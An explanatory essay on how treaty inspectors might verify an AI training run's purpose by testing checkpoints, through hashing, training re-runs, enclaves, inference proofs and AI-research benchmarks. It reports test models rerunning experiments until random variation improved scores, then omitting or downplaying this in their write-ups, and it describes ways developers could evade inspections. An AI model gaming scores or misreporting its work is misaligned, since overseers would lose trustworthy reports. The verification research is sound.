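# Inferring a training run's purpose from capability evaluations of its checkpoints

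## Why inspectors would ask what a training run is for

Checkpoint evaluation is a proposed way to verify an arms-control agreement on artificial intelligence. Inspectors from one state would test saved copies of an AI model that a developer in another state is training. They would try to judge from the scores whether the developer wants to sell the model to customers or use it to replace AI researchers. Strategists worry more about replacing researchers, because AI systems that build better AI systems could give one country a lead that no other country could close.

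The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have no such agreement. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and set up a channel for communicating about incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that a dialogue had begun, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) points out that the September arrangements are not arms control because they include no verification or enforcement. Checkpoint testing would be part of a treaty that has yet to be negotiated.

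### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. It is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing nodes joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called its weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that training runs through a very large number of examples and adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. Engineers do not write the network's rules themselves. The weights store what the model has learned, so anyone who copies the file of weights has in effect copied the model. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

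In pretraining, the network learns to predict text. The result is a base model, which knows a great deal but is poor at following instructions. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out long tasks on a computer. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Developers used to get most of their improvements from bigger models and more pretraining. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since early 2025, the gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting the model use more computing power while it answers. An inspector who sees only the base model may therefore see little of what the developer is building.

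Next the developer's own staff start to use the model, often well before any customer does. This stage matters a lot here because a company could automate its research without ever putting a product on the market. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a March 2026 poll of 130 people on the company's research teams about Mythos Preview, then its strongest model. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the model as without any AI, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. In April the company withheld the model from release, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. When a developer does release a model, it sells access to it or publishes the weights for anyone to download.

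During training, the developer saves the weights at intervals, and each saved copy is a checkpoint. Engineers keep checkpoints so that they can resume from the last good copy if hardware fails or a change to the training goes wrong. A checkpoint is intermediate if training continues after it and final if training has ended. Both kinds run like any other model, so whoever holds one can set it tasks, give it tools and score its work.

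### Sabotage, and the value of telling runs apart

The main source of the argument that governments will care about a rival's training runs is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, an AI entrepreneur. They define superintelligence as AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain. A state that alone had such a system could dominate all others if it kept control of it, and would endanger everyone if it didn't. Both outcomes threaten the state's rivals, so they would probably threaten or carry out preventive sabotage, according to the summary in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*. The paper calls the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

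The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear doctrine, but the mechanism is different. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) stress in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, their reply to critics, that under MAIM a state disrupts a rival's project before it succeeds. The means escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to strikes on data centers and wider hostilities.

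Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* assigns probabilities to three premises about what would happen if the United States led in AI: China expects a lone American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless (about 70%), China then takes action that sets American AI back by at least six months (about 60%), and the United States gives way rather than risk a world war (about 60%). Multiplying these gives roughly a one in four chance that the whole sequence happens and slows AI development. Sabotage on that scale requires only the first two premises, which together have a probability of about 42%. The inputs are one analyst's guesses, but probabilities of this size are high enough to plan for.

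*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) is more doubtful about preventive war, arguing that it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. The paper allows that they might take the risk if the rival were about to gain a decisive advantage, especially if its leading AIs were evidently in an "intelligence explosion", a rapid self-reinforcing rise in ability. Much therefore depends on how a project looks from outside, and a state that is merely training a chatbot gains if it can show that. Its rival gains too, because it avoids starting a conflict over a chatbot and can reserve its alarm for projects that warrant it. *Superintelligence Strategy* also calls for states to learn to distinguish destabilizing projects from acceptable ones, to avoid "maiming datacenters that merely run consumer-facing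 AI services".

### Intelligence recursion

MAIM is meant above all to deter an intelligence recursion. *Superintelligence Strategy* uses this term for AI research that is "fully autonomous", unlike today's research, in which AI only assists people. In the proposal's example, a developer has an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times the pace of a human, and makes 10,000 copies of it. In theory, the copies would match the output of a million researchers working around the clock.

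The multiplication counts only labor, but progress also needs experiments, which need chips. Anthropic expects that once AI systems design their own successors, the pace will depend on the supply of computing power and on how efficiently the systems learn to use it. A million researchers sharing one company's chips would spend much of their time waiting to use them. The strategic argument still holds, because even a severalfold speedup in research could turn a state's lead of months into one that its rivals could not make up.

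The definition depends mainly on the word "autonomous", which doesn't draw a sharp line. As of May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, with engineers directing and reviewing the work. By the paper's definition, that is still assistance. In an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026, a group of Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers, working for about a week, had closed roughly 23% of the gap between a poor result and the best achievable one. The agents closed 97% of the gap in 800 hours of combined running time, at a computing cost of about $18,000. They designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. This work could be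 classed as either assistance or a small case of recursion.

Delaney therefore calls recursion a fuzzy line, which a state could cross in steps too small for any one of them to justify a response. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adds that a state that waits for a working recursion before reacting leaves itself almost no margin. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections a recursion takes months to years to produce superintelligence, which is enough time to disrupt it. They also argue that a red line can deter without being exact, although they concede that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would not. If MIRI is right about the margin, inspectors have to look earlier, at the training of the model that would make the recursion possible.

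### Whether rivals can see enough

This sort of deterrence requires each side to know roughly what the other is doing. Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that neither will. States can most easily watch chips, computing power and data centers, but these are poor guides to progress because a better algorithm can substitute for hardware. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American policymakers with R1, a model it had built for considerably less than leading American models cost. Progress may also come in bursts that end before intelligence agencies understand them, and the work is spread across many companies and sites. Spying is also a provocation, especially because an agent who can measure a rival's progress can usually steal it as well.

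Arnold is most persuasive on the consequences of mistakes. If China stockpiled advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, Washington might mistake this for a bid for superintelligence and begin sabotage. Or Washington might miss a new model architecture and find out too late. Counting chips more accurately would not prevent the first mistake, because a data center training a commercial assistant can have the same hardware and draw the same power as one training an automated researcher.

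Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a problem in any race to superintelligence, with or without their doctrine, and that MAIM at least pushes states toward openness. They mention measures such as verifying where chips are located and using AI to help inspect data centers, and they expect these to supplement espionage and sabotage over time. In their account, the barest form of MAIM needs no treaty, but the more stable forms include verification and enforcement. Their reply is fair, but it does not provide the missing observations. Arnold also objects that tools for AI-assisted verification do not yet exist and may arrive too late.

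*Superintelligence Strategy* holds that the threat of sabotage lets a state demand inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because the threat is credible only if the state can tell when its rival has crossed the line, and it needs the inspections to know that. This is a real difficulty when one side forces inspections on the other. It seems to be much less of one when both governments would rather show their harmless runs than have them mistaken for something else, and Delaney argues that both countries would have an interest in sound verification once mutual deterrence is in place. Such governments could begin with what each is willing to open to inspectors, and would then have to decide what the inspectors should try to find out.

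### Three hypotheses about a run

Put precisely, the inspector has a training run in front of them and three hypotheses about what the developer intends at the time of the inspection:

- The developer is training a product for sale. Its own staff may use the model too, as they would any good tool, but people will go on directing the research.
- The developer is training a system to automate AI research, that is, to do the researchers' work with little or no human direction. It may never offer the model to a customer.
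- The developer means one model to do both jobs.

A training run could have an aim other than automating AI research, such as producing a military hacking tool. Inspectors for a treaty on automated AI research would not need to establish that aim, though it would matter a good deal to other agreements.

All three hypotheses concern a plan, which is not a property of the weights. A model built for sale might be able to run a recursion that nobody intended, and one built to replace researchers might fail to run it. Plans also change. A company that trained a model for the market can decide to keep it in-house, or a government can make that decision for the company, so the inspector's answer can become outdated.

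The third hypothesis is the most awkward, and it is plausible because Anthropic already sells the same family of models that writes most of its code. If one model can serve both purposes, evidence of a planned product does little to rule out automation.

### Why testing the model appeals to negotiators

Testing a checkpoint lets an inspector examine the model itself, rather than rely on what the developer says the run is for. A developer with something to hide would write its plans and budgets with the inspector in mind. If it describes a system as a customer-service assistant, but the checkpoint can design and carry out a research program, the inspector has learned something that the description left out. The inspector can set tasks and score the answers without seeing the training code or data. Testing can also take place during training, which partly addresses Arnold's worry about speed.

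Arms control inspectors have examined weapons directly before. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, they had to distinguish between types of missile with as little disruption as possible, and experts developed a detector that did so by measuring neutrons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) uses this example to argue that AI has no equivalent physical measurement against an objective standard that would reveal a harmful outcome in advance. Checkpoint tests are the closest available substitute, but not a close one, because a model's score depends heavily on the prompts, tools and extra training the tester uses, while a neutron count depends little on the inspector's skill.

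Proposals for treaties have begun to use such tests anyway. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) gives an example agreement that would limit code to 5% of the training data and require the final model to score below some threshold on benchmarks of AI research. Evaluators would probably fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to bring out what it can do. The paper warns that nobody can currently put an upper bound on an AI's capabilities, so a low score would not prove that the model can't do AI research. Inspectors also can only test the checkpoints of a run they know about, and Anthropic judges training runs to be far easier to conceal than missile silos.

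## Making sure the checkpoint tested is the one that was trained

A developer that has declared a training run still decides which file to give the inspector. The file could be an early checkpoint or a smaller model from another project. A score from either is evidence about the wrong model, even if the inspector chose an excellent test.

A mild version of this happened in public in 2025. LMArena, a website that ranks chatbots by having people compare their answers, ranked an "Experimental" version of Meta's model Llama 4 Maverick. LMArena later said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customized to appeal to human raters (quoted in Willison, 2025). It then set about ranking the version Meta had released, which it could do because anyone could download those weights. An inspector examining a rival's secret model has no public copy to test instead.

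*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, splits the checking of declared work into two subgoals. The inspector first verifies that the developer generated its models and their outputs as claimed, and then that the models have the properties the agreement requires. Capability tests serve the second subgoal but are useless until the inspector has met the first. For a checkpoint, meeting the first means showing that the weights came from the declared run and that the test answers came from those weights.

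### Fingerprinting every checkpoint

A cryptographic hash is a short string computed from a file. Changing a single weight changes the hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same hash. The developer hashes each checkpoint when saving it and gives the inspector only the hash. If the inspector later asks to test that checkpoint, a matching hash shows that the file has not changed since. Cankaya's MIRI working draft, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, gives an example rule under which developers would commit in this way to every checkpoint, the training data behind it, and their scaffolds.

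Hashing is already widely used, but it proves only that a file existed on a certain date, so a developer could hash the checkpoints of a decoy from the first day. To tie the hashes to the real training run, Yonadav Shavit proposed in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) that AI chips record fingerprints of the weights in their memory. Cankaya prefers network taps, devices that copy the traffic between chips, because inspectors could add them to existing data centers. Baker and colleagues expect a determined state to get around both until engineers have done much more work on them.

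### Re-running a stretch of training

Shavit also proposed that inspectors check a run's history by repeating parts of it. The developer records the starting weights, the code, the training data in the order they were used, and the random seed, a number from which the software derives its random choices. The record must also include the running averages that the training software uses to size its adjustments, because training cannot resume exactly from the weights alone. The inspector picks two neighboring checkpoints. On a computing cluster that both sides trust, technicians load the earlier one, train it on the recorded data and compare the result with the later one. If they match, the later checkpoint was produced from the earlier one as recorded.

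A dishonest developer might invent a training record for weights it obtained in some other way. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud had the developer commit to the random seed in advance, so that it couldn't search for a convenient one. They also used the fact that a model temporarily does unusually well on examples it has just seen. If a checkpoint shows no such effect on the data that supposedly came just before it, the record is probably false. Their methods caught every attack on such records known from earlier research.

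Inspectors could not yet rely on partial re-runs to catch a state that cheats. Even without cheating, a re-run rarely matches the original to the last digit, because rounding errors depend on details such as the order in which chips add numbers. Inspectors must therefore allow small differences, and a cheat can try to hide changes within them. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to fool partial re-runs as an open problem. The trusted cluster does not exist either, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls it "a tall order".

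Reinforcement learning makes this harder to check, because much of the recorded data consists of attempts at tasks by earlier versions of the model. Repeating the weight updates shows that they follow from those attempts, but the inspector must also check that the model really made the attempts. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) describes growing interest in verifying inference (the running of finished models) first and training later, and calls training arguably harder to verify.

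### How many links to check

Suppose the developer commits to N checkpoints. Counting the step from the starting weights to the first checkpoint, the run has N links, of which k are false. The inspector re-runs m different links, picked at random. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to pick b things out of a. There are C(N, m) equally likely selections, and C(N − k, m) of them contain only true links. If a re-run always exposes a false link, the chance of catching at least one is

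P = 1 − C(N − k, m) / C(N, m).

When m is small compared with N, this is close to 1 − (1 − k/N)^m. With one false link it is exactly m/N. For a run with 1,000 links of equal length, the chances are:

| False links | 10 re-runs (1% of the training compute) | 50 re-runs (5%) | 250 re-runs (25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 25% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 94% |
| 50 | 40% | 93% | over 99.9% |

A developer can substitute a different model with only one false link, by committing to genuine checkpoints up to some point, switching to a weaker model, and training that model honestly from then on. Random sampling would probably miss the switch. But a jump between unrelated models moves the weights much further than ordinary training does between two checkpoints, and measuring that distance takes little enough computation to do for every link. *Proof-of-Learning* (Hengrui Jia and colleagues, 2021)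 suggested re-running the largest changes first. The developer could spread the switch over 50 small steps to hide the jump, but re-running 50 random links would then find at least one false link 93% of the time. Inspectors should also always re-run the link that leads into any checkpoint they test, since a last-minute swap may falsify only that one.

More re-runs also mean more false alarms. If 1% of honest links fail to match because of hardware faults or software bugs, 50 re-runs produce at least one false alarm about 40% of the time. A second re-run will expose a fault in the inspector's equipment, but not one that occurred during the original training. Cankaya wants the parties to agree beforehand on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that ends in a finding of either error or malice.

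The chance of detection needed to deter cheating depends on the stakes. Under a rule Cankaya borrows from cryptography, cheating is not worthwhile if the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds the expected gain. With a 40% chance of detection, the penalty would have to be more than two and a half times the gain. A state that expects a decisive lead from automating AI research may not consider any penalty large enough to deter it. Early detection would help more than a larger penalty, because rivals could stop the project before the state gained that lead. Inspectors should therefore re-run links while training is still going on.

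### Branches that nobody declared

A developer could mislead an inspector even if everything it declared about the tested checkpoint's training were true. It could pretrain one base model openly, copy it, and post-train the copies separately, one as an assistant for the inspector to test and the other as a secret research system. RAND's framework covers this case with another pair of subgoals, under which inspectors verify that known data centers do only what their owners have declared and that no hidden ones exist. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data center's operator shows that the center's verified work leaves too few chip-hours for a violation.

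Sensors may help with the accounting. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of the electric current drawn by a GPU, the usual type of AI chip. A detector fitted only to idling and inference flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, including training disguised in five different ways. It can fail without warning if the operator trains a model during the recording that sets the baseline. The experiment separated training from inference, which suits a site that has promised not to train at all. An inspector of a branched run would have the harder task of distinguishing a permitted branch from a secret one when both show up as training.

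### Testing inside a secure enclave

Once inspectors trust a checkpoint's origin, they still need to know that the test answers come from that checkpoint. A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a protected part of a processor that keeps data hidden from the machine's owner. The hardware signs a certificate that identifies the code running inside. For an inspection, both governments would approve a test program. The program would load the weights, compare their hash with the developer's commitment, run the tests and release only the scores. This would keep the weights hidden from the inspector and the questions hidden from the developer.

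All of this assumes the chip is trustworthy. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, points out that an enclave shifts trust to the chip vendor's signing keys and firmware, and to the chip's resistance to leaks through side channels such as power use. Cankaya doubts that rival states would trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments or their own. In his design, separate machines repeat the computation in an isolated facility and the parties cross-check the results, so the two sides don't have to trust the same chip.

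Miller (2026) reports in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that several providers already sell inference inside enclaves, and that OpenAI said in November 2026 it was testing the approach. Miller also describes how a security researcher planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for anyone who used them. The AI marketplace OpenRouter then disconnected three providers, apparently including one that runs only enclave-based inference. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 mechanisms for governing AI at the inference stage and found that 15 had a technical basis in commercial production, but none was adequate against a highly capable state that deploys the model itself.

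### Proving which model answered

Cryptographic proofs could remove the need to trust the chip. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype released in November. The developer first publishes a commitment to the model, then attaches to each response a proof that the committed model produced it. The proof does not reveal the weights. Inspectors could send questions to the developer's data center and check the replies on their own computers. Anthropic suggests such proofs could help verify compliance with requirements on the pace of AI development.

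The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, the large model that had caused the confusion at LMArena, which has 400 billion weights. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) is about 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check. Producing proofs takes roughly 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. That is practical for a sample of test answers, but hardly for everything a company's staff do with a model.

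FlashProve's limits matter more to an inspector than its cost. Solberg (2026) notes in *Sable* that it handles windows of 1,024 tokens and by default checks only one token of the reply. An optional setting checks every token by a looser standard. A test of research ability can run for hours and produce far more than 1,024 tokens. FlashProve also does not check sampling, the partly random choice of each next word, so a developer might generate many answers and submit the worst. If someone cuts a reply short, FlashProve accepts it as a shorter reply.

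FlashProve also proves the output of a stand-in for the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic, because exact proofs are hard to build on the rounded arithmetic that AI chips normally use. Solberg reports that the stand-in's first choice of next word differed from the ordinary model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. These differences can compound over a long task, so the stand-in's score may not match the score of the model the company actually runs.

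Two other systems published in November make different compromises. Solberg's system covers whole replies, including sampling, and handles up to 16,384 tokens, but about 20,000 of its proofs would leak a secret model's weights. Song's system works with the model as the company runs it and checks random samples of the computation, but at its default settings a developer could replace just under half the words in every answer and still pass. Some of these gaps may close soon, since three systems appeared that month. If a trusted cluster already holds the weights, inspectors can use methods that need less computation, such as *TOPLOC*, which stores a 258-byte fingerprint for every 32 tokens and caught every substitution in its tests.

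These proofs of inference don't show where the weights came from. A developer could supply valid proofs for a decoy model, so inspectors would still need the chain of links connecting the tested checkpoint to the training run. Cryptographic proofs of training are much further from use on frontier models.

### Which checkpoints to demand

Saving checkpoints at regular intervals makes the chain possible and lets inspectors follow the model's progress. The developer should have to commit to all of them before learning which ones the inspectors will test. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, and the extra data needed to resume training makes each checkpoint several times larger. A thousand checkpoints might need around ten petabytes of storage, which would cost little compared with the run.

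The base model at the end of pretraining belongs on the list because every later version, including any secret branch, descends from it. Inspectors also need a checkpoint from the end of each stage of post-training.

For a treaty on AI research automation, the most important version is the one used inside the company, which is also the easiest to miss because customers may never see it. Cankaya's example rules would require approval for internal deployment as well as public release. Inspectors could arrive unannounced, hash the weights on the company's servers and check whether the hash matches one of the commitments, then do the same for the scaffold. A match would establish where the checkpoint came from, though the developer could still have weakened it during training. Employees also know which model they work with. Baker and colleagues point out that whistleblower programs and interviews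 need little new technology, although their value depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

### What inspections give away

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that the access that reassures a rival also reveals things the rival can exploit. A state willing to comply with a treaty may therefore refuse the inspections that would prove its compliance. If no level of access gives the rival enough assurance without weakening the state's security too much, the two sides won't reach an agreement.

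Checkpoints are an extreme case of this conflict because copying one gives an inspector the model itself, whereas examining a missile doesn't give an inspector the missile. Re-running training exposes even more, since the trusted cluster must also hold the code and data, which a rival could use to build the next model. Hashes reveal little beyond the run's timetable. Enclaves and proofs fall in between, since they hide the weights if they work as intended.

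As Lawfare describes the general principle behind such methods, one side runs agreed code on its private data, and the other sees only a result it can verify. This protects the model, but the result still gives the other side intelligence. A rival would learn from a high score on AI research tasks how close the developer is to automating that research, which might prompt the race or sabotage that the treaty was meant to prevent.

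Scher and Thiergart are hopeful because physical access can often substitute for technology that is not ready. With the tools of 2026, though, this requires more of the access that Coe and Vaynman expect states to refuse. Hashing is the exception, since developers could use it to commit to their checkpoints now, before any treaty exists, while spending almost nothing and revealing almost no secrets. Without those commitments, a future inspector would have no way to tell an old checkpoint from one the developer made last week.

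## Choosing tests of the ability to do AI research

Once the inspector has the right checkpoint, the next decision is what to test it on. AI research involves too many kinds of work for a single test. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, divides a frontier company's research into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and rates each from 0 to 5 for how far current systems automate it. An inspector can manage with five parts:

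- writing and debugging the code that trains models
- running experiments, which includes fixing crashed jobs and keeping to a budget
- choosing which experiments to run
- inventing new methods
- judging results, including whether a project deserves more time

Researchers often call the ability to choose what to try and judge the results "research taste". *TastyBench*, an early attempt to measure it, separates strategic taste (picking the problem) from tactical taste (designing experiments and interpreting them). Most tests of taste so far measure the tactical kind. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed AI researchers, who considered engineering easier to automate than coming up with ideas. Test results since then have mostly supported their view.

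Whether a company could do without researchers altogether depends on the model's weakest research skill, but its stronger skills can still speed up research. If engineering takes up a fraction f of researchers' time and AI cuts that to zero, research goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast, or five times as fast if f is 80%, as long as the company has enough chips. A model could therefore give its owner a large lead even if it invents nothing.

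### Engineering

Later tests have followed the pattern of three from 2024 and 2025. One is RE-Bench, published in 2024 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It has seven problems, such as making a piece of chip code run faster. Each attempt starts with a working but mediocre solution, a machine with one to six H100s (a common AI chip) and a way to score each improvement. METR had 61 specialists work on the problems for eight hours at a time. With two hours per problem, the best models of 2024, which tried things quickly, scored about four times as high as the specialists. With eight hours, the specialists were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours in total they scored twice as high as the models.

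OpenAI's MLE-bench, also from 2024, uses 75 past contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model. The original leaderboards show whether an AI system's entry would have won a medal. The best system in 2024 won medals in about 17% of the contests. By January 2026, the agent ML-Master 2.0 had reached 56%.

For PaperBench (2025), OpenAI asked models to reproduce 20 recent machine-learning papers without the original code, and graded the attempts on 8,316 small items. The best model scored 21%. On three of the papers, people who had or were pursuing PhDs in machine learning scored 41% after 48 hours, while OpenAI's o1 model scored 27%.

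*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that agents now reproduce published research far better than they did two years ago. Agents are also approaching the cost-effectiveness of expert researchers on problems where the aim is to improve a known score, as in RE-Bench, according to METR work cited in *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026).

"Speedruns", in which competitors train a small model to a fixed quality as fast as possible, show how quickly this changed. In mid-2025, leading models struggled to reproduce known speedrun improvements even with detailed hints. In 2026, the company Prime Intellect reported agents that beat its human baseline. In one of its experiments, agents start from a script that needs 3,290 training steps, compared with 2,600 for the latest claimed record, and must find the improvements themselves.

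### Choosing experiments

Chips limit how many experiments a company can run, so an automated researcher has to choose its experiments well. TasteVal measures this skill separately from coding. The model under test designs experiments and interprets the results, but can't write or run the code. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, carries out the experiments and reports back. The eight tasks include choosing pretraining data and making models resist adversarial prompts. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one H100 and 120 hours of elapsed time.

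Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. The experts used the same coding agent under the same limits, with no AI help in designing experiments. At least two people attempted each task, and the better or best attempt became the human standard. The main measure is a ratio:

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needed to reach a score ÷ computing time the model needed to reach the same score

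Two attempts rarely end with the same score, so the comparison uses the time each took to reach the lower of the two final scores. If the expert reached that score after 40 hours and the model after 20, the multiplier is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 reached a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The interval is wide because multipliers vary greatly between tasks. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, against $9,123 for an expert. Since December 2025 the leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months, while the quality of their final results, regardless of computing time, has doubled only every 14.6 months. Models are therefore improving faster at matching an expert with fewer experiments than at surpassing the expert's result, so an inspector should record both the multiplier and the quality of the final result.

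The transcripts also show where models are careless. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, whereas the strongest experts began by measuring how much results vary between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the scoring rule on four of the tasks, since researchers at the frontier usually have to devise their own measure of progress. With the rule hidden, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance.

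### Inventing methods

Jaffe and Sherburn had a model sort 540 of the submissions by originality, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, which weakens this as evidence against the models. Forty hours on one chip is enough to combine known techniques well, but probably not enough to expect a new one. To test invention, an inspector needs a problem for which people have already invented something that the model hasn't seen.

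Epoch AI built its test InnovationEval around such a problem. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 were each told to develop a new post-training technique that would beat a strong baseline, with 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Human researchers had recently done this with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

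Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, or 15% after adjusting for how much its method slowed training, and even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement, but this failure deserves less weight than Sol's because, according to Kirgis and colleagues, Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. Both models also reran nearly identical training until random variation produced a better number. Fable 5 mentioned this only in passing in its write-up and Sol left it out, so an inspector who scored the write-ups would have scored both models too high.

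Kirgis and colleagues ran a more open-ended test. They gave Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas language models adopt and the other about detecting when data has shifted away from a model's training data. Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus rented chips. The unpublished papers' authors graded its papers as they would conference submissions, and gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

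The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and people stepped in only for matters such as a software bug, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing. The researchers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own. The problems began when early experiments failed. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents dropped ambitious ideas because of small tests, then responded to criticism by adding caveats rather than starting again. They finished with more than half of their model budget unused. When the researchers repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, they saw most of the same mistakes.

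Two papers is a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. Some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, and they disclose this. Still, the grades were not close, and the reviews are public.

### Strong on scored tasks, weak on open ones

Opus 4.8 wrote both of the rejected papers, yet its multiplier of 0.84 in TasteVal was statistically indistinguishable from the best expert attempts. The tasks seem to explain the difference. With a reliable score, a model can try something, check whether the score improves, and repeat this hundreds of times with little effort. On an open question, it has to decide what would count as progress, and a wrong decision early on spoils all the work that follows. Training probably widens the difference. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on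 Verifiable Tasks* (2026), reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, and is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction. The Claude agents in Anthropic's April experiment also worked toward a score that people had defined.

Tests of judgment fit this explanation. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) showed models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which was better. Experienced researchers would agree with the reference answers about 77% of the time. Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had six models write more than 90,000 proposals from the literature up to 2025, then compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of each field but fell far behind on concrete approaches. In November, METR staff scored new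 AI evaluations that models had designed and judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America.

"Weak at invention" is too simple a summary, though. In the Kirgis study, the first ideas were fine but the judgment that followed was poor. Newer models that already knew about SDPO still failed to match the original result, which suggests that carrying out an idea was also a problem. An inspector therefore can't tell from a low score on an invention test which ability is missing. Epoch ran a useful control by giving Fable 5 the text of the SDPO paper. If a model fails even when it has been given the idea, the inspector learns about its execution but very little about its originality.

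Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research rather than on steadily improving known measures. If it depends mostly on the latter, a model's weakness on open-ended questions should not reassure an inspector much. The weakness may also be temporary. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image classifier quickly, in which Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly shortened the training schedule, while Fable made kinds of changes that they had not managed.

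An inspector should therefore report the parts separately. An average could hide the one weakness that keeps people in charge of the research, and a test battery of only scored tasks would miss it completely. General rankings don't solve the problem. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead its capability index (a single score combining many benchmarks).

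### How tests wear out

A test saturates when the best models score so high that their scores no longer show which is better. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs to fix. The last few points often reflect errors in the test. In ImageNet, a set of labeled pictures, about 6% of the validation labels are wrong or ambiguous. If the trend in TasteVal continued for a year, the leading multiplier would grow sixteenfold, so tests named in a treaty could stop being useful before the treaty was ratified. In the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR responded by adding more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones.

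Public tasks also leak into training data. A developer's web crawler may pick up the solutions by accident, and the model then recalls an answer while appearing to work it out. RE-Bench's environments, Kaggle's contests and PaperBench's papers are all public. Jaffe and Sherburn keep their tasks secret for this reason, and an inspector would have to do the same.

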